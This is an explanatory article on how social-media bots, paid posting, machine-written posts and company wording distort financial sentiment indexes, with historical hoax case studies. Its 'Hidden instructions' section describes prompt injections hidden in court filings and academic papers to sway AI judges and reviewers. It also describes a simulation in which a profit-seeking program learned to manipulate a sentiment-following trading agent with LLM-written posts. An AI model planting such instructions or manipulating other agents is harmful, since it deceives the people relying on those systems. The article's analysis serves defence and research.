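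On average, 60% of the tweets in a peak were retweets, compared with 23% in the whole collection. Many tweets in the peaks listed a few large companies alongside several tiny ones, mostly from the over-the-counter market, where listing rules are loose. The companies listed together were mostly in unrelated industries, and their sizes varied more than those of companies in randomly chosen groups.

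For the 100 largest peaks, the researchers examined all 25,957 accounts that had posted or retweeted. A program that looks for unusually similar sequences of behaviour classed 71% of them as bots. Twitter later suspended 37% of all the accounts, and the program had flagged 94% of those. That overlap gives some support for the program's classifications, but about 9,600 flagged accounts stayed active and could be bots that Twitter missed or real people who behave alike.

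A tweet that names Apple and ten penny stocks counts towards 11 companies' scores unless the ticker mapping assigns it to only one, and 500 retweets of it count 500 times in a plain mean. Counting identical text once and ignoring posts with many tickers would have reduced this campaign's effect with little effort. The first rule works less well when a language model rewords every copy. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examines a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts for purposes such as cryptocurrency scams. Such accounts may look normal individually, but they post and interact in very similar ways.

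### How much of the discussion is machine-written?

In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025), Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues provide the most careful measurement of machine-written posts about stocks. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on articles from the investment site Seeking Alpha and on messages from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets. On Seeking Alpha, the machine-written share rose from almost nothing in November 2022 to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell to 3% by the end of 2024 after the editors banned machine-written articles. On WallStreetBets, which has no editorial review, the share rose to about 7% by December 2024.

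The 7% applies only to messages of more than 50 words, which were 8.5% of the messages collected. Nobody can reliably classify the shorter messages, which make up most of a count of posts.

The Decoder reports that the detection company Pangram analysed over a million posts, on all topics, that users of its browser extension encountered between April and June 2026. Pangram classed 9% of posts of 50 to 250 words on X as fully AI-generated, and 3% on Reddit. For longer posts, the shares were 29% on X and 13% on Reddit. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* puts fake accounts at 17% of stock market conversations in 2025, up from 13% a year earlier, though Cyabra sells detection software and so has an interest in a high number. In one of its examples, a single account wrote more than 17,400 posts about Tesla. A plain mean would count every one of those posts, while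 a rule of one vote per account would count them as one.

Machine-written posts need not be false or coordinated. On Seeking Alpha, favourable machine-written articles preceded higher returns over the following week, with no later reversal, so an index that excluded them would lose information. Seeking Alpha privately checks identities and forbids multiple accounts, while WallStreetBets does not restrict them, so the same averaging rule protects an index much better on Seeking Alpha than on WallStreetBets.

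### Paying people to post

Some crypto services, known as "InfoFi", paid real users in crypto tokens for posts and interactions on X, according to *X Bans Crypto Reward Apps*. They tracked this activity through X's API, the interface that lets outside programs read the site. Kaito, the best known, combined rewards with leaderboards. Projects could thus buy discussion that looked spontaneous in an index's data.

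On 10 January 2026, the head of the data company CryptoQuant said that bots had published 7,754,367 crypto posts in one day, an increase of 1,224% (Basu, 2026, *Elon Musk Promises Algorithm Transparency As Crypto Bots Flood X*). That implies a previous level of about 586,000 posts. In *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, Spirkovski attributes the jump to the reward systems. This is plausible, but a one-day count cannot establish it.

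On 15 January, X banned apps that reward users for posting and revoked their API access. ForkLog quoted X's head of product blaming the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Kaito closed its reward programme, Yaps, and its competitor Cookie ended a similar programme, Snaps, according to *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* (Shahid, 2026). Kaito's founder conceded that a reward system open to anyone was no longer viable, Unchained reported. Kaito moved to a marketing service that selects its creators and also covers YouTube and TikTok.

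The ban therefore stopped automatic payment for posts on X but not paid promotion. Anyone who keeps a crypto sentiment index should mark 15 January 2026 as a break in the data, because a fall in posts after that date may only reflect the end of those payments.

### Crowds that mean what they post

Many people posting the same opinion at the same time may simply agree. WallStreetBets grew from 500,000 members in July 2018 to 10.7 million in June 2021, largely because of the surge in GameStop shares, and many newcomers openly urged each other to buy and hold. They were real investors who meant what they posted. An index of investor mood that excluded them would have missed the largest change in mood that year.

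One person running hundreds of false accounts counts as hundreds of people in a sentiment index. Synchronised posting alone cannot distinguish these accounts from a sincere crowd, whose members also react to the same news and repeat the same slogans. Shared creation dates, recycled profile pictures and near-identical histories across unrelated topics are better evidence of false accounts. Paid posters fall between the two groups because they are real people whose enthusiasm may be insincere, and only a disclosure or payment record can establish that they were paid.

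Detection studies should therefore include genuine crowds for comparison. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026), for example, compares messages during pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers talk up an asset and then sell, with surges in discussion that follow ordinary market moves. A publisher unsure about a group of accounts can calculate the index with and without them. If the two values differ widely, the publisher can warn customers without having to decide whether the accounts are sincere.

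### From the index to traders and prices

Posts that move a sentiment index may not change what its followers trade, and those trades may not move the price. In *Manufactured Authenticity*, Long and Huang (2026) studied 996,834 tokens on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency in seconds. Tokens with formulaic promotional descriptions drew more replies, but their ownership was no more widely spread, so a visible signal can be stronger without wider buying. Replies could still trigger purchases by a few of the trading bots that use reply counts to decide what to buy. The study measures associations, and tokens with formulaic descriptions may also differ in other ways.

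Prices can also influence posts. *Strategic bot activity in financial social media* (2026) found that bots on Twitter from 2019 to 2022 concentrated on stocks that were already falling or under heavy selling pressure. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that machine-written posts on WallStreetBets became more common after surges in retail buying. Trading volume and volatility were higher after those posts, but the excitement that prompted the posts could also have caused the increases.

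A simulation can avoid this problem by running the same market with and without the posts. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) took every Nasdaq order placed on five days for eight stocks and one fund and replayed them through a simulated exchange, where two programs traded alongside them.

One program learned by trial and error. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood score between -1 and +1. Llama 3.2, a small open model from 2024, then wrote a post expressing that mood. The program's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and its instructions did not mention manipulation. About once a minute, the other program read a sample of posts, used the language model RoBERTa to label the sentiment of each, added up the confidence scores for each label and traded in the direction of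 the label with the highest total.

| Average result per trial | Learning program could not post | Learning program could post |
|---|---|---|
| Learning program | $533 profit | $803 profit |
| Sentiment follower | $17.30 loss | $19.75 loss |

Byrd concludes that the program learned to control the mood of its posts so that the follower's trades benefited the program. The program's profit rose by 50% on average, with increases for seven of the nine securities, and the follower's loss grew by 14%.

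The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Each security had only 20 trials per condition, and profits varied widely between securities. If the trials are treated as independent, the $270 increase has a standard error of about $200, so it could be due to chance. The follower lost only $2.45 more once the other program could post, and the follower did better on five of the nine securities. Almost all the extra profit must therefore have come from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react.

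The learning program may also have posted too little to move the index. The simulated feed contained roughly 100 background posts a minute, and the program added about two. If the follower sampled all posts equally, only about 2% of those it read came from the program, which would rarely change the strongest label. A third condition, in which the program posted moods at random, would have shown whether its choices mattered. All the comparisons also used the same hour of trading that the program had trained on. In Byrd's earlier test without posts, the program's average profit fell to about $20 when it traded later the same day.

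The simulation is still useful as a design because it shows how a program rewarded only for profit could come to manipulate without anyone intending it. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) controls the share of hostile posts an agent reads, which gives more direct evidence that such posts can mislead automated traders.

Evidence about prices is even scarcer. Cresci and colleagues left the effect of the bots they studied on prices to future work. Paid stock-promotion articles offer a more direct test. Byrd's simulator could be used to compare prices on the same replayed day with and without the posts, but the published results cover only profits and losses.

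## Allowing for company reports worded to suit machine readers

A company that wants a better sentiment score doesn't need fake accounts, because it writes many of the texts that trading systems score. It can also find out fairly easily which words lower the score. The best evidence that companies use this knowledge comes from US annual and quarterly reports, mostly from before large language models came into use.

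### Counting machine readers

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, asked whether companies change their wording when they expect software to read it. They used download records from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, for 2003 to June 2017. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day or belonged to a known web crawler. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to 165 million in 2016 (78%).

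A download does not prove that a trading program used the text, but five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The first profitable trade after a filing also came 13 to 22 seconds sooner at companies with many machine downloads.

The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company could expect by averaging the machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. Companies that could expect more machine readers published reports that software could process more easily, for example with tables that a program can separate from the text. The number of other downloads made no difference.

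### Before and after the 2011 word list

Loughran and McDonald's finance word list allowed a before-and-after comparison. If companies write for software, those with many machine readers should cut the listed negative words more than other companies do, and only after the list's publication in 2011. For contrast, the researchers also counted negative words from the Harvard psychological dictionary, an older general-purpose list that should show no such change. In simplified form, they estimated:

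- negative words per 100 = a × machine downloads × after + b × machine downloads + c × other downloads + controls + company effect + year effect

"After" is 1 for reports filed in 2012 or later and 0 for those filed in 2010 or earlier, and downloads are on a logarithmic scale. The company effect accounts for anything constant about a company, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed for all companies at once. The coefficient a therefore measures how much more the wording changed at companies with many machine readers.

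In a 2022 presentation, Cao and colleagues estimated the coefficient *a* at -0.050 for the finance list. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads, 1.763, therefore goes with 0.09 fewer negative words per 100. Downloads are measured on a logarithmic scale, so that increase means nearly six times as many downloads. The table repeats the calculation for the Harvard dictionary and for Loughran and McDonald's other lists.

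| Type of word | Average per 100 words | Change after 2011 | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, finance list | 1.63 | -0.09 | -5% |
| Negative, Harvard dictionary | about 4 | +0.05 | +1% |
| Litigation ("claimant") | 0.97 | -0.10 | -10% |
| Uncertainty ("contingency") | 1.43 | -0.04 | -3% |
| Weak confidence ("possibly") | 0.52 | -0.06 | -12% |
| Strong confidence ("always") | 0.30 | -0.01 | -4% |

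In a report of 50,000 words, the change amounts to about 44 of 815 negative words. That would rarely move a company far in a ranking, because the middle half of reports ranged from 1.19 to 1.98 negative words per 100. However, the estimate leaves out any change that all companies made, and the researchers saw negative words become rarer everywhere.

The small rise in negative words from the older Harvard dictionary suggests that some writers replaced words on the finance list with words that only that dictionary counts as negative. The paper's text mistakenly describes the reverse.

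### Did companies avoid the word or the event?

The argument for cause and effect depends on timing. Until 2011, the use of finance-list words relative to Harvard words followed parallel trends in the third of reports with the most machine readers and the third with the fewest, and then the trends diverged. Journals take an unpredictable time to publish finance papers, so Cao and colleagues think it unlikely that the finance list's publication coincided with some other cause.

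That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009. Few researchers cited it before 2011, so companies may well have learned of it late, but if word spread gradually, there is no sharp date to test. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC also phased in a rule requiring companies to supply financial statements in machine-readable format. And companies were recovering from the financial crisis, which would have given them less bad news to report.

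This last point matters because the words that declined most include "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "misstatement", which name events. A company may use "restatement" less because it wants to avoid the word or because it no longer has to correct its accounts. The researchers therefore allowed for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. They did not allow for other events, such as plant closures, lawsuits and falling sales, so the 10% drop in litigation words could partly reflect the end of lawsuits from the crisis.

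The Harvard comparison is also inconclusive. Most of the Harvard dictionary's negative words are neutral in finance, so a real improvement in a company's business would reduce its use of them much less than its use of words on the finance list. Companies with many machine readers also tend to be large, with volatile shares. The regression controls for size and volatility, but not for a possible change in their effect on wording after 2011.

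Other results fit deliberate wording better. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut listed words less, and companies about to raise a lot of money cut them more, although a company raising money may also be doing well. At least one chief executive, Luke Ellis of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. Deliberate wording probably explains some of the change, but we cannot tell from these data how much.

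### Newer software and managers' voices

Cao and colleagues looked for the same reaction to BERT, the 2018 Google language model that FinBERT is built on. The SEC had stopped releasing download records by then, so they instead used the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. Companies with a larger share owned by such firms reduced the proportion of negative sentences in management's discussion of results more than others did. But the data end in 2019 and leave out 2018, so they cover only one year after BERT's release. The researchers also scored the sentences with a version of FinBERT from 2020, which no company could have used to test a 2019 report.

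The researchers also ran audio software on 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016. Managers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive for each additional standard deviation of machine downloads of their company's reports, and slightly more excited. The result held after the researchers controlled for how far earnings beat forecasts. However, this test has no before-and-after comparison, and it relies on the assumption that investors who download reports by machine also analyse calls that way. It shows only a correlation, which is weaker evidence than the word counts provide.

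### Advice on writing for language models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how companies adapt to current language models, but there is plenty of advice on how to do it. FGS Global, a communications consultancy, lists words that machines "like", such as "growth" and "strengthen", and words that lower a script's score, such as "headwinds" and "uncertainty". It lists "increase" as favourable, except when it appears with "costs", which makes it unfavourable, so the advice already assumes software that takes nearby words into account. Everything-PR's *The Earnings Call Communications Playbook* (2026) sets out 21 days of preparation for a call, with attention to AI retrieval at every stage.

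Companies can also test drafts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to build alternative versions of earnings calls and estimate how analysts would respond, and suggests that managers could test different framings this way. *Execs can game sentiment engines, but can they fool LLMs?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, attributes executives' unusual optimism on calls to their knowing that machines are listening. None of this shows how many companies follow the advice or whether it works.

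A company can have a model draft its report without trying to influence the model that scores it, so figures on AI-written reports don't show how often companies word reports to suit machine readers. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites an estimate that generative AI produced up to 4.5% of new disclosure content in 2024, and a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor relations staff said they used AI.

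### Hidden instructions

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a company hiding text or instructions for AI readers in a securities filing. People have done it in other documents that they expected software to evaluate:

- In Connecticut, a litigant added white-on-white text telling any AI to agree with the motions. According to Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, the judge noticed odd white space on a paper copy and imposed a sanction in August 2026.
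- In Brazil, a labour court sanctioned two lawyers in May 2026 for hidden text aimed at the court's AI tool, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes.
- Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a report of 17 papers with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews.

The case nearest to finance involves a report on tokenized bank deposits, which was not a securities filing. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes finding an instruction planted in the report and thinks the report's authors were unaware of it.

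Companies may be more careful than litigants because their filings stay in a public archive. Or perhaps nobody has searched thoroughly. EDGAR keeps the code of each filing, so anyone could scan it for white or tiny text.

### How a useful measure wears out

Suppose 20 of 100 companies are in trouble, and a fund sells the shares of any company whose report uses more than two words per 100 from a list of negative words. At first, the rule flags 16 of the troubled companies and wrongly flags eight healthy ones. Then some of those 24 learn the rule. If the list includes "declined" but not "lower", a writer can change "sales declined 8%" to "sales were 8% lower" at no cost.

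| Who rewords | Troubled companies sold | Healthy companies sold | Share of sales that were right | Troubled companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 8 | 67% | 4 |
| Half of the troubled and half of the healthy | 8 | 4 | 67% | 12 |
| Three-quarters of the troubled, none of the healthy | 4 | 8 | 33% | 16 |

If troubled and healthy companies reword equally often, the fund's sales are right as often as before, but it misses three times as many troubled companies. A fund that reviews only the trades it made would not notice these extra misses. If mainly the troubled companies reword, the rule becomes little better than selling at random, which would be right 20% of the time. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to influence it.

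Cao and colleagues found that the finance list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as the example would suggest. They point out that published trading signals often weaken anyway, and one likely reason is that traders using the same signal compete with each other. The list still has some value. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) used its March 2026 edition and found that counts of negative and uncertain words still captured part of what a more specialised measure of workforce problems did.

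### Secrecy, context and reported figures

A fund can keep its measure secret so that companies cannot calculate their own scores, but they can still look at similar ones. FGS Global, for example, advises clients to review the scores of their past calls on platforms such as FactSet. Secrecy suits a private fund better than a published index, whose customers need to know what they are buying. Changing the formula regularly makes what companies have learned outdated, but the user then has to rescore old reports to keep the series comparable.

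New measures often become public too. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) measured how often managers used passive phrasing. Among companies that beat forecasts by the most, those with the least passive phrasing saw their shares rise 4.38% on the day, compared with 2.74% for those with the most. After disappointing results, passive phrasing made no difference on the day but predicted negative returns over the next 61 trading days. Managers who learn of these findings can have their next script rewritten in the active voice.

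Models that read context make simple word swaps less useful, since "declined" and "were lower" should get about the same score. *CEOs beware* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports on a study which found that language models can also infer when executives are not being forthcoming on earnings calls. But a company can often use the same models as the fund and keep revising until the score improves. Leippold and Turetken's paraphrases, which changed many of FinBERT's labels, suggest that this can work, at least on older models.

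Checking the wording against reported figures is harder to get round, because changing a profit figure costs far more than changing an adjective. The user estimates how negative a report should be, given the company's sales growth, profit, debt and earnings surprise, and calculates:

- unexplained tone = actual negative words per 100 − expected negative words per 100

If the value expected from the figures is 1.9 and the report's actual value is 1.4, the unexplained tone is -0.5. Some companies always write cheerfully, so a change from a company's usual unexplained tone matters more than the level. A sudden drop in negative words without better figures is a reason to read the report closely, but it should not automatically count against the company, because managers may know of a new contract that the figures don't yet show. A system that ignored everything the figures can't confirm would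 lose most of the reason for reading text.

### Clear writing or deception?

Some rewording makes a score more accurate. Cao and colleagues' slides include the sentence "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted", which a word count could easily treat as bad news. Writing "The project is on schedule" instead helps both people and software. The researchers consider easier formatting harmless or even welcome. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, Romanek recommends clean data tags and links between tables and footnotes, but also earnings calls that are "human and honest".

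The opposing view is that a company that picks words for their score is trying to influence trades without giving investors new information. Cao and colleagues themselves warned in 2020 that the feedback between algorithms and writers could lead to manipulation. FGS Global's list shows how easily advice on style can affect substance. If a company facing real uncertainty removes the word and puts nothing in its place, both human readers and software lose the information.

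A reasonable test is whether a careful person would learn the same facts from both drafts. A draft that leaves out a plant closure fails, and so does one with hidden text, which software reads but people cannot see. "Sales were 8% lower" passes, even if the company chose it only to raise its score. Defenders of such wording can say that the fund picked a crude measure, and critics can reply that the company knowingly exploited it at the expense of the fund's investors. Legal liability for misleading statements is a separate question. The fund rarely has evidence of intent, but it can test whether the score still distinguishes troubled companies from healthy ones.

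## Estimating the loss to a trader and the effect on market prices

News reports of a hoax usually give one large number, the fall in a company's market value, but hardly anyone gains or loses that amount. Someone who wants to know what false text could cost needs to keep three sums apart:

- victim's loss, for someone who sold = shares sold because of the report × (price after the correction − price received)
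- manipulator's gain = profit on trades before and after the report − costs
- change in market value = change in the share price × all the company's shares

The Emulex hoax of 2000 shows how much they can differ, because the culprit's trades became public. Mark Jakob had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80. A week later the price was above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000, according to the SEC (2000). He then emailed a false press release to Internet Wire, his former employer. In it, he wrote that Emulex was under SEC investigation, that its chief executive had resigned and that it had made a loss instead of a profit.

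Internet Wire published the fake Emulex press release at 9:30 am on 25 August 2000, but the crash came only after a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29. After Emulex denied the story, the shares closed at $105.75, slightly above the price at which the crash had begun.

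The company's market value fell by $2.2 billion. If all of the 2.3 million shares had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have received 2.3 million × $62.75 = $144 million less than at the closing price. Their actual loss was smaller, and the buyers gained the same amount. Jakob made about $241,000, or about 0.01% of the fall in market value. Only $54,000 of that came from his short sale, and the other $186,000 came from 3,500 shares that he bought near the bottom and sold three days later.

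The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. He also had to repay about $353,000, covering his profit and the losses he had avoided, and pay a penalty of $102,642. The SEC's accounts don't mention trading programs, and people reading a newswire could have caused such a fall in 16 minutes.

### When lying pays, and when it stops

A manipulator takes a position, lets a false report move the price and closes the position before the correction. Jakob's second trade shows that someone who knows the correction is coming can also profit from it.

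This works only if other traders have some reason to believe the report. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed in *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) that an uninformed trader can profit just by buying and selling if others think the trader may be well informed. Rumours depend on the same uncertainty, since an investor who ignored every rumour would miss the true ones.

Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque asked in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) how long a dishonest source can keep this up. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a share is worth either $90 or $110 with equal probability, so it trades at $100. An honest source predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, while a manipulator, who says the opposite of what he believes, is right 20% of the time. Investors put the probability that the source is honest at 0.8.

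- chance that a favourable report is right = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- price after the report = $90 + 0.68 × $20 = $103.60
- chance that the source is honest, after a wrong report = (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

A manipulator who bought 1,000 shares beforehand can make up to $3,600 from the first lie. A second lie earns nothing, because the probability that the source is honest has fallen to 0.5, where its reports are as likely to be wrong as right and the price stays at $100. But one accurate report would restore that probability to 0.8, so a patient manipulator can mix lies with truth. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because honest sources also make mistakes. If they never did, a single wrong report would expose him permanently.

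Jos van Bommel's *Rumors* (2003) explains why someone with true information might spread it. A small investor who cannot afford a large position buys what he can and then starts a vague rumour. His followers cannot tell how good the news is, so they may push the price too high, and he profits again by selling to them. They can still gain on average if the rumours are informative enough, so they have a reason to keep listening.

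These theories assume that readers remember who misled them. The same source could repeatedly fool a trading agent that judges each post without remembering earlier ones. The risk of losing a reputation is also a weak deterrent where a new account costs about a cent, as on X. It doesn't deter someone who hijacks a trusted account, because the reputation at risk is the owner's.

### Did computers start the 2013 crash?

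Hijackers of the Associated Press account posted a false report of explosions at the White House at 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% in roughly two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554. It had recovered by 1:18, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*. Dawn also reports that investors sold $134 billion of stocks, but that figure is almost certainly lost market value, not sales. Wang and Saxena put the lost value at $136 billion for the S&P 500.

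Sources disagree about what started the fall. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blames a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Nearly two weeks after the crash, regulators had not identified the firm that ran the program. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex thought people had traded first. He told Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, that the first high-speed firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. He thought programs that follow the market then joined the selling.

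The delay is good evidence against a program that sold the instant it read the tweet, but it does not rule out a slower program, such as one that waited for other accounts to repeat the news. R&D World, describing an academic study of the episode, reports that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash.

The evidence about what fast traders did next is firmer. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) uses trading records from the Toronto Stock Exchange, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes, and ranks brokers by how quickly their clients had offered new prices that morning. In the first 20 seconds after the tweet, brokers with faster clients were better at cancelling offers to trade at outdated prices. Over the next two minutes, they did more of the trading at the new prices. A faster broker earned about 79 Canadian cents per second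 more than a slower one from standing offers to buy or sell.

That result measures reaction speed and doesn't show that any program read the tweet, because a program could have reacted to falling prices elsewhere. The researchers also valued every trade at 1:10:00, two seconds before an AP journalist announced the hack. A slow dealer who had bought the fund at the old price showed a loss at that moment, but would have recovered most or all of it by holding the fund for a few more minutes.

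Carrier Management (2013) attributes part of the fall to trading firms that withdrew their offers to buy, and part to automatic stop-loss orders, which sell once the price drops to a set level. These orders made some victims sell before the price recovered. If a stop-loss order sells near the bottom of a ten-minute dip, the trader's loss is permanent.

Nobody appears to have shown that the hijackers traded on their lie. In 2018 a grand jury indicted two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, for conspiracy and identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy* lists no charge of market manipulation. The Washington Times (2018) reported that both men were still at large that May and that a third man had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016.

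### A hijacked regulator and a headline without an author

At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024, intruders used the SEC's X account to announce falsely that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The SEC's press staff denied it from the chair's account at 4:26 and from the hijacked account at 4:42, according to the SEC (2024). Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 and then fell by more than $2,000, so anyone who had bought beforehand needed to sell within minutes to profit.

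The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* reports that Eric Council Jr., who had taken over the phone number linked to the account, received a 14-month sentence. He also forfeited $50,000, the amount he admitted receiving for this kind of work. Prosecutors said the aim was to manipulate the price of bitcoin, but they gave no figure for anyone's trading profit. Neither agency discusses automated trading, so its part in the price move is unknown.

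The tariff headline of 7 April 2025 may not have been a deliberate hoax at all. At about 8:30 am, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Some 100 minutes later, a headline was circulating that Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructed the order of events:

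- 10:09: stock prices begin to climb
- 10:11: a small X account posts the headline, the earliest post found
- 10:13: Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it
- about 10:14: the television channel CNBC mentions it on air, and Reuters later runs a story citing CNBC
- 10:33: CNBC reports the White House's denial

The S&P 500 rose more than 7% and soon lost nearly all of that gain, according to Fortune (2025). Market value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025).

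Prices moved before the earliest known post, so that post probably did not start the rally. The owner of the account that posted it said that trading desks had been sending the headline around from 10:09. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account said they judged the headline credible partly because the market was already moving, but the rumour may itself have caused that price rise.

Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. This is plausible at that speed, but the claim isn't based on a measurement of who traded. The headline's origin was still unclear the next day. Trump announced a real pause on 9 April, so even the loss to someone who bought at the top depends on when they sold.

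Defenders can use the four cases to estimate a range of losses. The table shows the loss for a hypothetical trader with $16,000 at stake who acted at the worst moment and reversed the trade after the correction. The bitcoin figure is based on an assumed price near $47,000 before the post.

| Case | False report to denial or halt | Worst loss on $16,000 | Manipulator's known profit |
|---|---|---|---|
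| Emulex, 2000 | 59 minutes | about $9,700 | $241,000 |
| Associated Press, 2013 | 2 minutes | about $160 | None known |
| SEC account, 2024 | 15 minutes | about $700 | Not published |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | 24 minutes | about $1,000 | None known |

The largest loss by far came from news about a single company. A false report about the whole economy changes total market value more, but usually moves each price by a smaller percentage. The table can't be used to estimate the effect of the average false report, because these are famous cases and hoaxes that moved no price rarely become famous.

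### Paid articles and the cost to honest writers

Paid promotional articles on investment sites show the effects of less dramatic lies. In April 2017, the SEC acted against schemes that used such articles to promote stocks. In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found that the fraudulent articles had raised both retail trading and prices. After the SEC made the fraud public, retail investors traded less on all news on these sites, including honest articles. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5% and price volatility by 1.3%.

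The researchers consider the decline in trading consistent with concern about fraud. It resembles the drop in credibility in the rumour models, except that honest writers also lose credibility because of other people's lies. None of the three sums includes that loss. The decline may not have been entirely harmful, however, since some investors may have stopped acting on poor information.

Other researchers disagree about the effect on prices. Advisor Perspectives (2018) concludes that the market discounted fake articles, based on a study in which the price reaction to them did not differ statistically from that of a matched control sample. If the control sample consisted of honest articles, the same result could mean that false articles moved prices about as much as true ones. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* provides evidence against that interpretation. Using Seeking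 Alpha data, it found that prices reacted less to fake articles than to legitimate ones, even though the fake articles attracted significantly more attention. It found no evidence that commenters could detect the fakes.

In the study that Advisor Perspectives describes, the companies involved were tiny, with an average market value of $41.3 million. Research reported by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) found that writers of fake articles favour companies with complex accounts and little forward guidance, and publish more in the days before quarterly results. A loss estimate based on large stocks could therefore miss the companies where false text is most common.

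### A backtest in which victims sometimes gained

Wang and Saxena tried to estimate how much money false news costs a trading agent. They ran their GPT-4o-mini agent day by day for two months on each of six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 borrowed. A bullish item led the agent to trade about $16,000 of stock, or 80% of its $20,000 buying power, but this is the size of the order rather than the loss.

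A single false item made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 better off after one favourable item and $125 better off after one unfavourable item than it did without an attack. Rizvani and colleagues' worst case, a 17.7-point drop in return from one altered day, is far outside that range. Repeating the false news throughout the period had larger effects, shown here as the change in the account's final value:

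| Stock | Repeated false good news | Repeated false bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | -$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | -$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | -$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | -$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | -$309 |

False good news left the agent richer on five of the six stocks because it made the agent own shares that happened to rise. Micron accounts for most of the average gain, which is $590 without it. The false news also increased the agent's risk, deepening the largest fall from an account's peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and by nearly 17 on Microsoft. Wang and Saxena reasonably conclude that the attacker chooses the direction of the trade, but whether the victim gains or loses depends on the market.

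However, the backtest leaves out the main way people lost money in the historical hoaxes, which was buying at an inflated price just before a correction. It filled each order at the next available opening price in the historical record, which the invented news had never affected. The experiment therefore measures the loss from holding the wrong position for a while, and may badly understate the loss from a false report that other traders also believe.

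### How one order moves a price

Large orders move prices because they use up the best available offers. In the simplest model, which goes back to the economist Albert Kyle, the effect is proportional to the size of the order:

- price move, as a share of the price = λ × order size in dollars
- extra cost of the order ≈ ½ × price move × order size

The liquidity factor λ (lambda) is higher for thinly traded stocks than for heavily traded ones. The ½ is there because the first shares trade near the old price and only the last ones trade at the new price.

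Wang and Saxena assume a λ of around 10⁻⁷ for a thinly traded stock. They do not state its units clearly, but if λ is the proportional price move per dollar traded, a $16,000 order moves the price by 0.16% and costs an extra $13. That fits their estimate of $5 to $20, which they calculated from the assumed λ rather than observed in a market.

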